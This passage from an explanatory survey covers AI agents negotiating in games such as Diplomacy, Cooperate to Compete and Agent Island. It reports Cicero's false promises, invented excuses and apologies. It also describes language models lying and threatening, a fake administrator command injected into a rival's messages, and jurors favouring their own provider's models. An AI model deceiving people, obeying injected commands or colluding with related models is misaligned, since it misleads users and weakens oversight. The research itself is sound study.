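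Cicero can't see the other players' messages to each other either, but it can allow for their coordination. In an invented example, suppose Russia will attack one of two provinces and Turkey will support an attack on one of them. If each is equally likely to choose either province, independently of the other, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. But Russia and Turkey can talk, so a network trained to capture how people coordinate might give 45% to each combination in which they pick the same province and 5% to each of the others. Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' moves and weights each one by the ratio of the network's probability to the probability if the players chose independently. Here, the matching combinations would get a weight of 45/25 = 1.8, and the others 5/25 = 0.2.

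Cicero then picks the move *a* that maximises

*u*(*a*) + 0.003 × log τ(*a*),

where *u*(*a*) is its expected score and τ(*a*) is the probability that a person in its position, after the same conversations, would make that move. The second term is the only part of the formula that directly favours keeping a promise, and it is small. Suppose people who had made a certain promise would keep it ten times as often as they broke it. Cicero would break it for a gain of 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007, which is less than 1% of the points in the game.

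Cicero's intent for itself is the move it has chosen. For the recipient, it considers only moves at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, and picks whichever is best for Cicero. Suppose Cicero is playing France, and England has a 50% chance of withdrawing to the North Sea, a 46% chance of staying in the Channel and a 4% chance of sailing away and leaving London undefended. France would gain most from an undefended London, but 4% is below the 5% cut-off. Cicero would therefore propose the withdrawal, which England might accept.

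The language model receives the board, the past messages and both intended moves. To learn to use the moves, it needed training data in which each message was labelled with the moves it was about. Players lie and change their plans, so the moves they actually made would have been poor labels. The designers instead trained another network to infer the moves from the conversation. They first removed the 5% of turns most likely to contain a lie, judged by how likely the other player was to complain of one afterwards. To label a message, they cut off the conversation at that point and added lines in which both players confirmed their orders. In a small test, the inferred moves matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

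For example, if Cicero plays France and plans to move into Burgundy with England's support, the model might generate a message asking England whether it is willing to support that move this turn (Meta AI, 2022). Experts judged 93% of the model's messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% when the model was given the board but not the intended moves, and 76% when it was given only the conversation.

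Cicero then filters the messages. Sixteen networks detect nonsense, such as a reference to the wrong province. In the online games described below, they rejected about half of the language model's messages. Another check removes messages that contradict the planned move. A third check estimates how the recipient would respond and removes messages that would hurt Cicero, for instance by telling England where France is about to attack.

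In the example, the new plan depends on England's answer:

| England's reply to the truce offer | What Cicero does |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic | Expects England to withdraw (85%), pulls back its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, because it doesn't trust France | Expects an attack (about 90%), attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast |
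| Agrees, but only if the French armies also leave Kiel and Holland | Pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies on the coast, since leaving would make it too vulnerable |

When time runs out, Cicero plays its latest plan. A commentary in Communications of the ACM points out that it does all this without directly representing thoughts a human player would have, such as "if I threaten Germany, they may turn to Russia". Its designers acknowledge that Cicero judges a message only by its effect on the current turn's moves and ignores how it may affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

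### Forty games against people

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. This comparison slightly exaggerates Cicero's lead because the scores in each game add up to 100%, so every point Cicero gained also lowered its opponents' average. Cicero's average was 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

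Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five. The one person ahead of it in that group had an average score of 35% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

The league allowed five minutes for each round of negotiation, and games stopped after eight game years. Short rounds suit a program that can hold six conversations at once, and they leave people little time to examine its mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure is one reason the mistakes didn't reveal to players that Cicero was a program, and they expect longer negotiations to be harder for it.

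The opponents also didn't know that they were playing with an AI. The designers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they feared that people who knew would treat it differently. In earlier games without messages, some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. No message during the 40 games showed that anybody suspected Cicero of being an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion after a game. The results therefore show how well Cicero negotiates with people who think it is human.

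### The dispute over its honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful". This has a reasonable basis, since Cicero writes each message to fit the orders it currently plans to give. A promise about the current turn should therefore be sincere when Cicero makes it, unless the language model strays from the plan and the filters miss the error. But Cicero may change its plan a minute later, and its planner gives it little reason to keep a promise that has become inconvenient.

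*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) examined transcripts of the games and called Cicero an expert liar. In one case, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. In another, Cicero played France and agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. Both are betrayals, but they don't show that Cicero was insincere when it made the agreements, because it could have changed its plan afterwards.

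In a third case, Cicero, again playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England protection if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero planned the invasion before it made the promise to England.

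Park and colleagues are right about the order of events, but Cicero's design makes "premeditated" a doubtful description. The planner chooses orders only for the current turn, and a network that imitates people fills in the moves for later turns. A promise to help England if somebody invades may not correspond to any planned order, so the filters may have had nothing to check it against. The promise was still deceptive by Park and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require a system to have beliefs or intentions. The language model had the conversation with Germany in its input when it wrote to England, and the message gave England a false belief that helped Cicero.

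Cicero also made false statements unrelated to its plans. After its servers went down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The designers had tried to prevent such statements by blocking about a hundred words and phrases. The language model had learned from people, who have private lives, and the planner did not control what the model said about Cicero's personal life.

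The 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who also described Diplodocus's attack on Austria. Zijlstra co-wrote the Cicero paper, so he isn't an independent witness, but he describes a form of deception that the paper doesn't mention. He says Cicero generally didn't lie about its plans. But when it was about to attack a player, an honest message would have revealed the attack, so its filters rejected every message it could write and it went silent. It sometimes also went silent after an ally had rejected its plan and proposed a worse one.

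On the next turn, Cicero quite often apologised, saying that it hadn't seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra assumes that it learned this from people, who often say such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't repeat it to the same player. Many players accepted it and kept cooperating with Cicero, which was by then in a stronger position.

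Cicero's silence involved no false statement, but its apology did, because Cicero reconsiders its plan whenever a message arrives. The trick came from combining a filter against giving away plans with a language model that imitates human excuses, and nobody designed it. Making an agent's messages match its planned orders doesn't make it honest about its past behaviour, its reasons or its plans for later turns. Neither Zijlstra nor Park and colleagues say how often Cicero misled people in these ways.

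### Did the talking help it win?

Jonathan Gratch, who studies dialogue systems, questioned how much Cicero's messages contributed compared with its planning. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* quotes his objection that about 10% of the messages were inconsistent with Cicero's plan or the board. That figure comes from ratings of messages before filtering, so people probably received fewer inconsistent ones. His main question was still reasonable, because none of the 40 games included a version of Cicero that sent no messages.

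In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied Cicero in 24 new games. Each game had two to four human players, who knew they faced an AI, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The human players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. They entered their planned moves before each negotiation and marked every message they sent or received as true or a lie.

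Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if they had been no better than the people. Comparing players who had the same starting power gives clearer evidence of its strength:

| Starting power | Cicero's average centres at the end | People's average centres at the end | Cicero's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7.9 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
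| Turkey | 6.9 | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Russia | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 6.3 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| England | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| France | 7.7 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| Italy | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues used a program that extracts moves from messages. They counted a player as persuaded if someone suggested a move the player hadn't planned and the player then made it. They counted a commitment as broken if a player said it would make a move and didn't.

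| Sender and recipient | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the recipient took for lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% | – |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% | 14.4% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% | – |

People were twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. Part of the gap may come from Cicero's design. It tends to suggest moves that the recipient is already likely to make, and a player who was going to make the move anyway doesn't count as persuaded. Some people may also have ignored good suggestions because they thought a bot had sent them.

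Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often. Neither figure settles the argument about its honesty. Only about half of the broken commitments that the detection program flagged were real, and the program can't detect a false promise of alliance, the kind Park and colleagues complain about. The rates are also per message rather than per promise, so a player who sends many messages without promises will look more reliable. The suspicions were poor evidence of lying, since people correctly identified only five of the lies other people told them.

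People admitted to lying in 273 messages to Cicero and 45 to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Dividing by the number of messages sent to each kind of player gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, so people lied more to Cicero, but by a smaller margin than in the published figures.

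Wongkamjan and colleagues also conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero, but the final score they report is weak evidence for this. They used the F-score, which combines the share of bots a player finds with the share of the player's accusations that are right. It rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, which shows that people changed their guesses as they played. But around two thirds of each person's opponents were bots, so a player who called every opponent a bot would score about 0.8.

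The main evidence that Cicero wins through strategy rather than through its messages comes from 180 games without people. In each game, three of the seven copies of Cicero could send messages and the other four played in silence. The three wrote freely in a third of the games, could send only messages about moves in another third, and had their messages replaced with random ones from old games in the rest. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while sending messages limited to moves, the most effective kind, added only 0.2 compared with random messages.

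Wongkamjan and colleagues note that the choice of power mattered 14 times as much as the choice of messages. That ratio is uncertain because the 95% interval for the effect of messages runs from −0.5 to 0.9 centres. The true effect could be zero or almost a fifth of an average player's holdings. Copies of Cicero also share expectations about how to play, so they may have less to discuss than agents that don't share them.

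Other results suggest that talking helped Cicero somewhat. In its designers' simulations, a version that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5% against six normal copies, below the equal share of 14.3%. In the league games, Cicero and its partners carried out an average of 2.6 supported attacks per game. If Cicero had kept the orders it had planned before each conversation, the average would have been 2.1. The people in those games averaged 3.5, so they gained more from their conversations than Cicero did.

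When the other players are programs that imitate people, an agent can also look like a very good negotiator just by sending many messages. Against six such programs, Cicero scored 32%, and a version that sent about four times as many messages scored 50%. Disconnecting the messages from Cicero's plans did not lower its score. The programs had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so they cooperated with whoever wrote to them most.

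A high score in Diplomacy is therefore weak evidence of skill at negotiation. Diplodocus, which played without messages, averaged 27% against people, about the same as Cicero averaged with messages. Although the opponents and conditions differed, the similar scores suggest that Cicero negotiated well enough to keep the advantage its planning gave it, but not that negotiation added much to that advantage.

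A better test would keep Cicero's planning the same and change only its messages, with people as the other players. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a small version of this test, with five to ten games in which Cicero could send people only messages about moves. If it won as often as before, its greetings, reassurances and apologies would have contributed little to its victories. Testing whether the messages about moves mattered would also require games in which Cicero sent no messages.

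## General-purpose language models in games of conquest

Cicero learned from tens of thousands of human games and used a planner built for Diplomacy to choose its moves. General-purpose language models have had no such training. A language-model agent receives the game state as text and responds with messages and moves, so the same model has to plan, bargain and write valid orders. Models from 2025 could finish games of full-press Diplomacy this way, though they made many mistakes. In Cooperate to Compete, a simpler game, the best model won about as often as people did.

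### Turning the board into text

The software that connects a model to a game is called a harness. In the Diplomacy harness that Duffy and colleagues built, the model gets a short block of text about each of its units instead of a map. For an Italian army in Venice, the block lists the neighbouring provinces and who holds them, the nearest foreign units, and the nearest supply centres that Italy doesn't own, with a route to each. The harness works out routes separately for armies and fleets, since an army can't cross water on its own. The model also receives its current goals, entries from a private diary, past orders, and a label for its relationship with every other power, from enemy to ally.

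A turn then runs as follows:

1. All the models write messages at the same time, to one player or to everybody. In the main experiment there are three rounds of this.
2. Each model summarises what it has agreed, states what it intends to do and whether it will keep its agreements, and updates its goals and labels.
3. Each model writes its orders in standard notation. If it takes longer than 30 seconds or writes an invalid order, the harness tries again, and if that fails the unit stays where it is.

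Two details in the prompts that Duffy and colleagues published could affect how often the models break promises. According to the summary prompt, the model won't see the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so a promise left out of the summary may be forgotten. The list of possible orders also leaves out support for other powers' units, the order an ally most needs, so the model must work out those orders for itself. This may explain part of the high rate of broken support promises described earlier.

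The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. This is a serious handicap because attacks need several units. If each order has a 14% chance of being invalid, independently of the others, all three orders in a three-unit attack are valid only 64% of the time. For most models, though not OpenAI's o3, the number of errors also grew with the number of units, so a player made more of them as it came closer to winning. Only about half of the valid orders to support a move succeeded. Some failed because an enemy attacked the supporting unit, and others had no effect, for example because the unit they named did something else.

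Duffy and colleagues replayed one position many times to find out which changes to the prompt reduced the errors. Three helped: repeating the possible moves in a short list, explaining support with twelve examples, and leaving out the orders from earlier turns, which the models tended to copy. All three together worked best. Most of the gain came from ordinary moves, and the explanation of support hardly improved the support orders themselves.

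Many models also left their units in place. Mistral-Small, a small open model, ordered 58.9% of its units to hold. Duffy and colleagues wrote three new prompts, each more aggressive than the last. In the first, they instructed the model to support its own attacks and then its allies' moves. In the second, they added that even a failed attack forces an enemy to defend. In the third, they wrote that holding never wins and described the units as "conquistadors, not castle guards". Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell to 45.8% with the first prompt, 40.8% with the second and 24.1% with the third.

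Devstral-Small, another small model, won 3 of 10 games as France with the original prompt and 9 of 10 with the most aggressive one. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap this large would appear in only about 2% of such experiments. The advice was exaggerated, since a holding unit may be a home centre's only defence. It probably worked because the opponents were passive too, and it might do badly against players who attack undefended borders. Such a large gain also shows that a Diplomacy score depends on both the model and its prompt.

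### The strongest models with and without messages

Duffy and colleagues used the plainer prompts for their main comparison, in which each model played France against six weak opponents. The scores weren't precise enough to rank the best models. o3 came first with an average of 41.2 points and a margin of error of 3.1. The next five models, Kimi-K2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and two versions of Llama, all scored within that margin.

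o3 and Kimi-K2 reached almost the same score in different ways. The other powers rated o3 much more favourably than they rated Kimi-K2, after allowing for the size of each player's army. Those good relations are why Duffy and colleagues suspect that friendship held o3 back, since its lead was larger without messages. But the published *p*-values imply a standard error of about 2.8 points for the change of 2.45 in its lead, so the change could easily be chance. If it is real, friendship isn't the only possible cause. o3 made few errors when it had many units, and that would be an advantage with or without allies.

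The final version of the paper by Duffy and colleagues appeared in March 2026, but the models in it date from 2025 or earlier, so its error rates and scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would play.

### Persuasion, threats and submission

Duffy and colleagues replayed a position in which every other power was Turkey's enemy. One of three models played Turkey and had a single round of talks to win the others over, while Mistral-Small played all the other powers. They counted a success whenever a power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, even if the rating only moved to "unfriendly".

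Appeals to reason, empathy and fairness hardly ever worked. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and apologies also did clearly better than the appeals. The most effective method was a false command, which succeeded 31% of the time. Turkey's message included a line, written as if by an administrator, ordering the recipient to obey. The false command also shifted the ratings more than twice as far as the best ordinary method.

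The false command works because a language model receives its rivals' messages and its real instructions as the same kind of text and can mistake one for the other. This has little to do with bargaining, and a human player wouldn't make the same mistake. Mistral-Small was the only target, so the figures don't show how easily a false command or an ordinary lie would fool a stronger model.

Threats could be effective too. In the first of two games that Duffy and colleagues describe involving Kimi-K2, the model played France and told Italy, played by Devstral-Small, to withdraw two armies or be invaded. Italy complied fully, but France invaded anyway. Its private diary contained a plan to disrupt Italy's southern holdings and expand further.

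In the second game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey, and o3, as Russia, demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Turkey could have defended itself but gave up the city. Russia then moved on Ankara and had eliminated Turkey by the autumn of 1905. Kimi-K2 accepted Russia's surrender terms and, as a parting gift, shared what it knew about Italy's plans.

Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that Kimi-K2 adjusts to the strength of its opponent. That is possible, but the prompts refer to players by country, so Kimi-K2 would have had to judge o3's strength from its messages and moves. Kimi-K2 might also simply give way to whoever threatens it, since France made the threats in the first game and Turkey received them in the second. Two selected games aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

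Models' ratings of their relationships with each other start out neutral and become more extreme as the game goes on. As a model gains centres, it comes to rate the others as enemies faster than they come to rate it as one. GPT-4o rated more than 40% of its relationships lower than the other side did, and Llama-4-Maverick rated about 40% of its relationships higher. Kimi-K2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek matched the other side's rating 60% to 70% of the time. Although Kimi-K2 judged its relationships accurately, it broke 51.2% of its promises, the highest rate among the four models whose promises Duffy and colleagues tracked. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest, at 35.2%.

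### People and models in Cooperate to Compete

In Diplomacy, a model can negotiate well and still lose because it writes bad orders. Cooperate to Compete makes the moves easier and favours more valuable. Its four players take turns, and each has a secret objective and a limited view of the map. At the start of its turn, a player gets two new troops, plus two for each region it holds. It may then attack, start one private conversation of up to eight messages, and place two support troops on other players' territories.

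A player can't use the support troops on its own territory and loses any it doesn't place. Giving them away doesn't directly weaken the player's own position, though it may help a rival win.

The help can be decisive. As in Risk, the players settle attacks by dice. The attacker must leave one troop behind and rolls up to three dice, the defender rolls up to two, and the defender wins ties. Suppose Green has two troops next to a territory that Red defends with one. Green can roll a single die once, and takes the territory with probability 15/36, or 42%. If Blue adds two troops, Green can attack up to three times, with three dice, then two, then one, and each time only its best die counts. It fails only if it loses every time:

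441/1296 × 91/216 × 21/36 ≈ 8%.

Blue's favour therefore raises Green's chance from 42% to 92%. In return, Blue gets whatever Green chooses to do later.

People won 41.5% of the 82 games that O'Neill and colleagues ran with one person and three language models in each. From the same starting positions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six models, won 44.6%, and the average agent won 22.0%. Both people and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly beat the average agent, but the margin of error on the human figure is about 11 points, so the result doesn't show which of the two plays better. On a common scale of strength, people were level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast, and ahead of GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast.

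People and models bargained differently:

| | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Agreements per deal, both sides together | 1.52 | 2.25 | 1.97 |
| Promises to send troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
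| Follow-through rate | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

(One passage of the paper gives the first human figure as 83.5%, but the detailed results have 73.5%.)

People received almost six promises of troops for each one they made. Gemini 3.1 Pro made nearly twice as many as it received but still won as often as people did, perhaps because it got other things in exchange, such as a promise not to attack, or because it was better at the rest of the game.

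People were also less reliable than the average agent, though the margins of error for the two overlap slightly. An early version of the paper concluded that humans are significantly less reliable partners than language models. The version that O'Neill and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026 claims only that the best human players kept their agreements significantly less often than the best model did.

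A low rate among people may reflect forgotten agreements as well as deliberate betrayal, whereas each model had the history of the game in its prompt on every turn. The participants also came from a single institution, so other people might bargain differently.

### Does harder bargaining win games?

The differences between people and models suggested ways to improve the agents. O'Neill and colleagues changed one player's instructions and had it play from 162 positions, including the original 82. With no extra instructions, the agent won 22.2% of these games, slightly less than an equal share (25%).

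An agent that couldn't negotiate won only 12.3% of its games. The other three players could still talk to each other, so this measures the disadvantage of being the only silent player. The agent lost almost half its wins, a larger drop than a silent Cicero suffered against six talking copies of itself. One reason may be that Cooperate to Compete gives every player free troops that only other players can use, and a player that never talks can't ask the others for theirs.

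In the other four tests, the agent could negotiate but received a short piece of advice:

- choose one partner at the start and return to it every turn;
- propose deals in its own favour, even if the other side might refuse;
- ask for support troops from whoever seems most likely to give them;
- use deception where necessary to convince others that what helps the agent also helps them.

The agent with one partner had a win rate of 16.7%, which wasn't significantly different from 22.2%. The three other instructions raised the win rate to between 30.9% and 32.7%.

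Hard bargaining succeeded because the other models tolerated it. When the agent was told to make ambitious demands, the share of its deals reached without a counteroffer fell from 68.5% to 51.5%, but 95.1% of its negotiations still ended in a deal, about the same as before. People reject more offers than the models do, so an agent using the same tactics against them might lose more deals.

The agent that asked for troops nearly doubled the promises it received per deal, from 0.29 to 0.56. The promises it made rose less, from 0.36 to 0.53, so it now received slightly more promises than it made.

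The deceptive agent had the highest win rate of the instructed agents, but won only three more games than the hard bargainer, 53 against 50 out of 162. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think lying works better than asking for more. The rise in the deceptive agent's deception rate is also hard to interpret, because an agent told to deceive is likely to write about deceiving in the private reasoning that the judge reads. The rate doesn't show how often the other players believed the agent.

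All the gains are somewhat uncertain. The *p*-values for the four significant differences range from 0.013 to 0.041. None of these differences would remain significant under a strict correction for five comparisons, which requires a value below 0.01.

Comparing all the players suggests something that no single test was designed to show. O'Neill and colleagues measured how far a player separates the opponents it attacks from those it talks to:

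1 − Σ min(attacks, talks) / Σ max(attacks, talks).

Both sums run over the player's opponents. Suppose Green attacks Red four times and opens talks with it once, then attacks Blue once and opens talks with it four times. Green's score is 1 − (1 + 1)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. A player that never talks to anyone it attacks scores 1.

| Player | Games won | Opponents it opened talks with | Separation of talks and attacks | Follow-through rate |
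|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to keep one partner | 16.7% | 1.20 | 0.96 | 77.0% |
| No extra instructions | 22.2% | 1.51 | 0.93 | 70.6% |
| Told to bargain hard | 30.9% | 1.62 | 0.90 | 63.9% |
| Told to ask for troops | 30.9% | 1.62 | 0.89 | 69.6% |
| Told to deceive | 32.7% | 1.75 | 0.87 | 62.2% |
| People (82 positions) | 41.5% | 1.94 | 0.85 | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (82 positions) | 44.6% | 1.88 | 0.84 | 77.7% |

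The more successful players approached more opponents and were more willing to talk to the ones they attacked. They may have won because they kept more options open, but doing well could also explain the wider contact, since players that survive longer have more time to approach everybody. Follow-through rates had no simple relationship to winning. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its word most often and won most often, so a player can succeed in this game without breaking many agreements, but the agent with one partner was almost as reliable and won least.

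The judge found deception in 31.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the average agent, although nobody had told the agents to deceive. O'Neill and colleagues point out that an ordinary game leads models to lie and betray, even though they would refuse a direct request to do so.

### Tactics in human Diplomacy

O'Neill and colleagues chose their instructions by looking for differences between people and models, whereas Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, looked for tactics associated with success among people. They used a language model, Qwen3-8B, to label each message in about 4,000 games from the website webDiplomacy for eight tactics. They then measured the correlation between the tactics a player used in a game year and the number of supply centres the player gained or lost that year, where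 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Tactic | What the message does | Correlation with centres gained |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | Discusses plans or goals for a move | 0.24 |
| Rapport | Builds trust between the two players | 0.20 |
| Sharing information | Passes on news about a third player | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | Justifies or speculates about moves | 0.18 |
| Apology | Expresses regret about a past move | 0.18 |
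| Compliment | Praises the recipient or its moves | 0.15 |
| Reassurance | Supports the recipient about its position | 0.15 |
| Personal thoughts | Gives the sender's opinions or feelings | 0.13 |

All eight correlations are positive but weak. With so much data, none is likely to be due to chance, but the largest accounts for only about 6% of the variation in players' gains. Programs that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time, compared with half the time for a simple guess. Eventual winners also used more of the tactics than losers did, even when both held the same number of centres.

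These results do not prove that the tactics cause success. Players who write more sentences also use more of all eight tactics, so the figures may largely reflect that successful players talk more. Li and colleagues adjust for length, but a player with a good position and willing allies also has more plans to discuss. Apologies are the clearest example, because a player who has just taken an ally's province has gained a centre and has a reason to apologise.

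Li and colleagues next compared models with people. They picked 1,000 points in the human games, had a model write the next message, and recorded how often it used each tactic per sentence. This gives a list of eight rates for the model, **m**, and another for people, **h**. One measure of the gap between them is the cosine distance,

1 − (**m** · **h**) / (|**m**| |**h**|),

which compares the mix of tactics and ignores how often a speaker uses them overall. With only two tactics, a person with rates of 0.4 and 0.2 and a model with rates of 0.2 and 0.1 would have a distance of 0. Li and colleagues therefore also measured the ordinary straight-line distance, which would be about 0.22 here.

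All three models tested gave less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, was the most similar to people. A version of Llama trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 differed most, especially in discussing moves and passing on information. That kind of training concentrates on mathematics and code, which may be why it didn't help.

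Fine-tuning on 18,420 human messages from phases when the sender was gaining centres brought all three models closer to people. The model that had started furthest away improved the most, but its cosine distance fell by only 2.2%, and Magistral's fell by 0.7%. Li and colleagues didn't have the fine-tuned models play any games, so it is unknown whether they would win more. Sounding like a successful player is also easier than having a good plan to discuss, and discussing moves was the tactic most closely related to success.

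O'Neill and colleagues did test their changes in play, and the ones that helped had more to do with the terms of a deal than its tone. They used a different game and different models, so friendlier messages could still matter in Diplomacy.

### Is Claude peaceable?

An early version of Duffy and colleagues' harness appeared in June 2025 as AI Diplomacy, a contest among 18 language models that viewers could watch live. The organisers ran dozens of games, some lasting up to 36 hours, according to *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, a newsletter from Every, the company that staged the contest. The models seemed to have distinct characters. Every's *AI Diplomacy* describes o3 scheming against other models and Anthropic's Claude often choosing peace over victory. The makers' launch note on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page says Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone, even when it was losing.

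One measurement in the later paper fits this description. Nearly every model sharply lowered its ratings of the other powers as it gained supply centres, but Claude Opus 4 did not. Duffy and colleagues tracked broken promises only for Kimi-K2, Mistral-Small, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, so the claim that Claude never betrayed anyone rests on what the organisers saw.

A year later, a model played quite differently in another game, described in *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026). The model, Claude according to the file name of the accompanying video, ran a civilisation with alliances on every border and was close to a diplomatic victory. For about a hundred turns, it failed to notice that France was winning by spreading its culture. When its peaceful countermeasures failed, it destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear weapons, but France still won.

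These accounts don't show that Claude became more ruthless between 2025 and 2026. The second describes a single game with different rules, and attacking a rival who is about to win is a betrayal only if it breaks an agreement. Claude may also have used force only because it had no other options left, a situation that a Diplomacy player can avoid by accepting a draw.

Prompts complicate comparisons between generations of models. Every's *To Improve LLMs Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, which followed the launch of AI Diplomacy, found that GPT-5's play depended heavily on its prompt, while Claude 4 was faster and more consistent. A change in the prompt could therefore be mistaken for a change in one model's character while barely affecting the other. To find out whether newer models betray more, researchers would have to test successive versions with several prompts each, using the same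 game, opponents and starting positions.

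## Language models in games of elimination

In Murphy's Agent Island, players vote to eliminate one another, so survival depends almost entirely on talk. The game has no dice, armies or map, whereas a player in a conquest game can lose because of unlucky rolls or badly written orders.

### Surviving the vote and winning the jury

The seven language models play under random code names, which hide the company that made each one. A round has four steps:

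1. In random order, each player picks another for a private talk.
2. In a new random order, each player makes a speech to everyone about why it should stay.
3. Each player secretly votes to remove one of the others and writes down its reasons. The player with the most votes is out, and a random draw settles ties.
4. Everybody, including the eliminated players, updates its notes on the game.

After five rounds, the last two players each make a final speech and the five eliminated players choose the winner, so a player has to eliminate its rivals without making enemies of them.

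Suppose, with invented numbers, that three players are left and A can decide whether to eliminate its ally B or the outsider C, who will then join the other four jurors in choosing the winner. B is popular, so A would have a 40% chance of winning each juror's vote against B, but a 60% chance against C. If A removes C, it needs three of five votes at 40% each, and its chance of winning is 32%. If it removes B, its chance rises to 68%, provided B is as likely as the other jurors to vote for A. If B votes for C out of resentment, A needs three of the other four votes, and its chance is 48%. Betrayal is still A's better option, but B's resentment removes more than half of the gain. If B and C were equally popular, and A had a 50% chance of winning each juror's vote against either, loyalty would give A a 50% chance of winning, while betraying a resentful B would give it only 31%.

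Murphy prints excerpts from one game that ended in a choice of this kind. In the first round, players X and Z (code names shortened here) made an informal pact not to vote for each other, and X later made a similar pact with P. When five players were left, Q complained that X and P were using identical phrases and must be working together. X, P and Z all voted against Q, and each gave the complaint as a reason. One round later, only X, P and Z remained.

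With three players left, nobody can keep a promise to spare both of the others. X and P voted out Z, X's first ally. X then told the jury that this vote proved X put principles above loyalty, but P won. Whether X broke its word is debatable, because its pacts made an exception for players who were evasive or contradicted themselves.

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (5.64), GPT-5.2 (3.10) and GPT-5.3-codex (2.86) had the highest Plackett-Luce skill ratings. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, about three times as many as it would have won if every player had an equal chance. The rating combines the ability to avoid elimination with the ability to persuade a jury, so we can't tell from it which GPT-5.5 is better at. The models received no reward for winning, and Murphy warns that they might behave differently if more were at stake.

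### Votes for one's own provider

Jurors favoured finalists from their own provider. In games where the two finalists came from different providers, Murphy found that a juror was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist if they shared a provider (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8), after adjusting for the general popularity of each provider's models.

| Finalist's provider | Extra support from jurors of the same provider | *p*-value |
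|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | below 0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 points | 0.127 |
| xAI | 7.5 points | 0.124 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 0.178 |

Murphy describes the effect as concentrated among OpenAI, Google and xAI, with none detectable for Anthropic. But only OpenAI's figure is statistically significant. The *p*-value for Google implies a margin of error of about 13 points, so Google's true preference could be zero, or it could be larger than OpenAI's.

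A same-provider preference as strong as that of OpenAI's models can decide games. If two finalists are otherwise evenly matched, but two of the five jurors share a provider with one finalist and vote for it 65.7% of the time, that finalist's chance of winning rises from 50% to 62%.

The code names make deliberate favouritism unlikely. A juror may be more convinced by a speech that resembles what it would have written. For the same reason, models from one company might also ally more easily during the game and later vote for their allies. The published analysis doesn't separate these explanations.

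### So Long Sucker without talk

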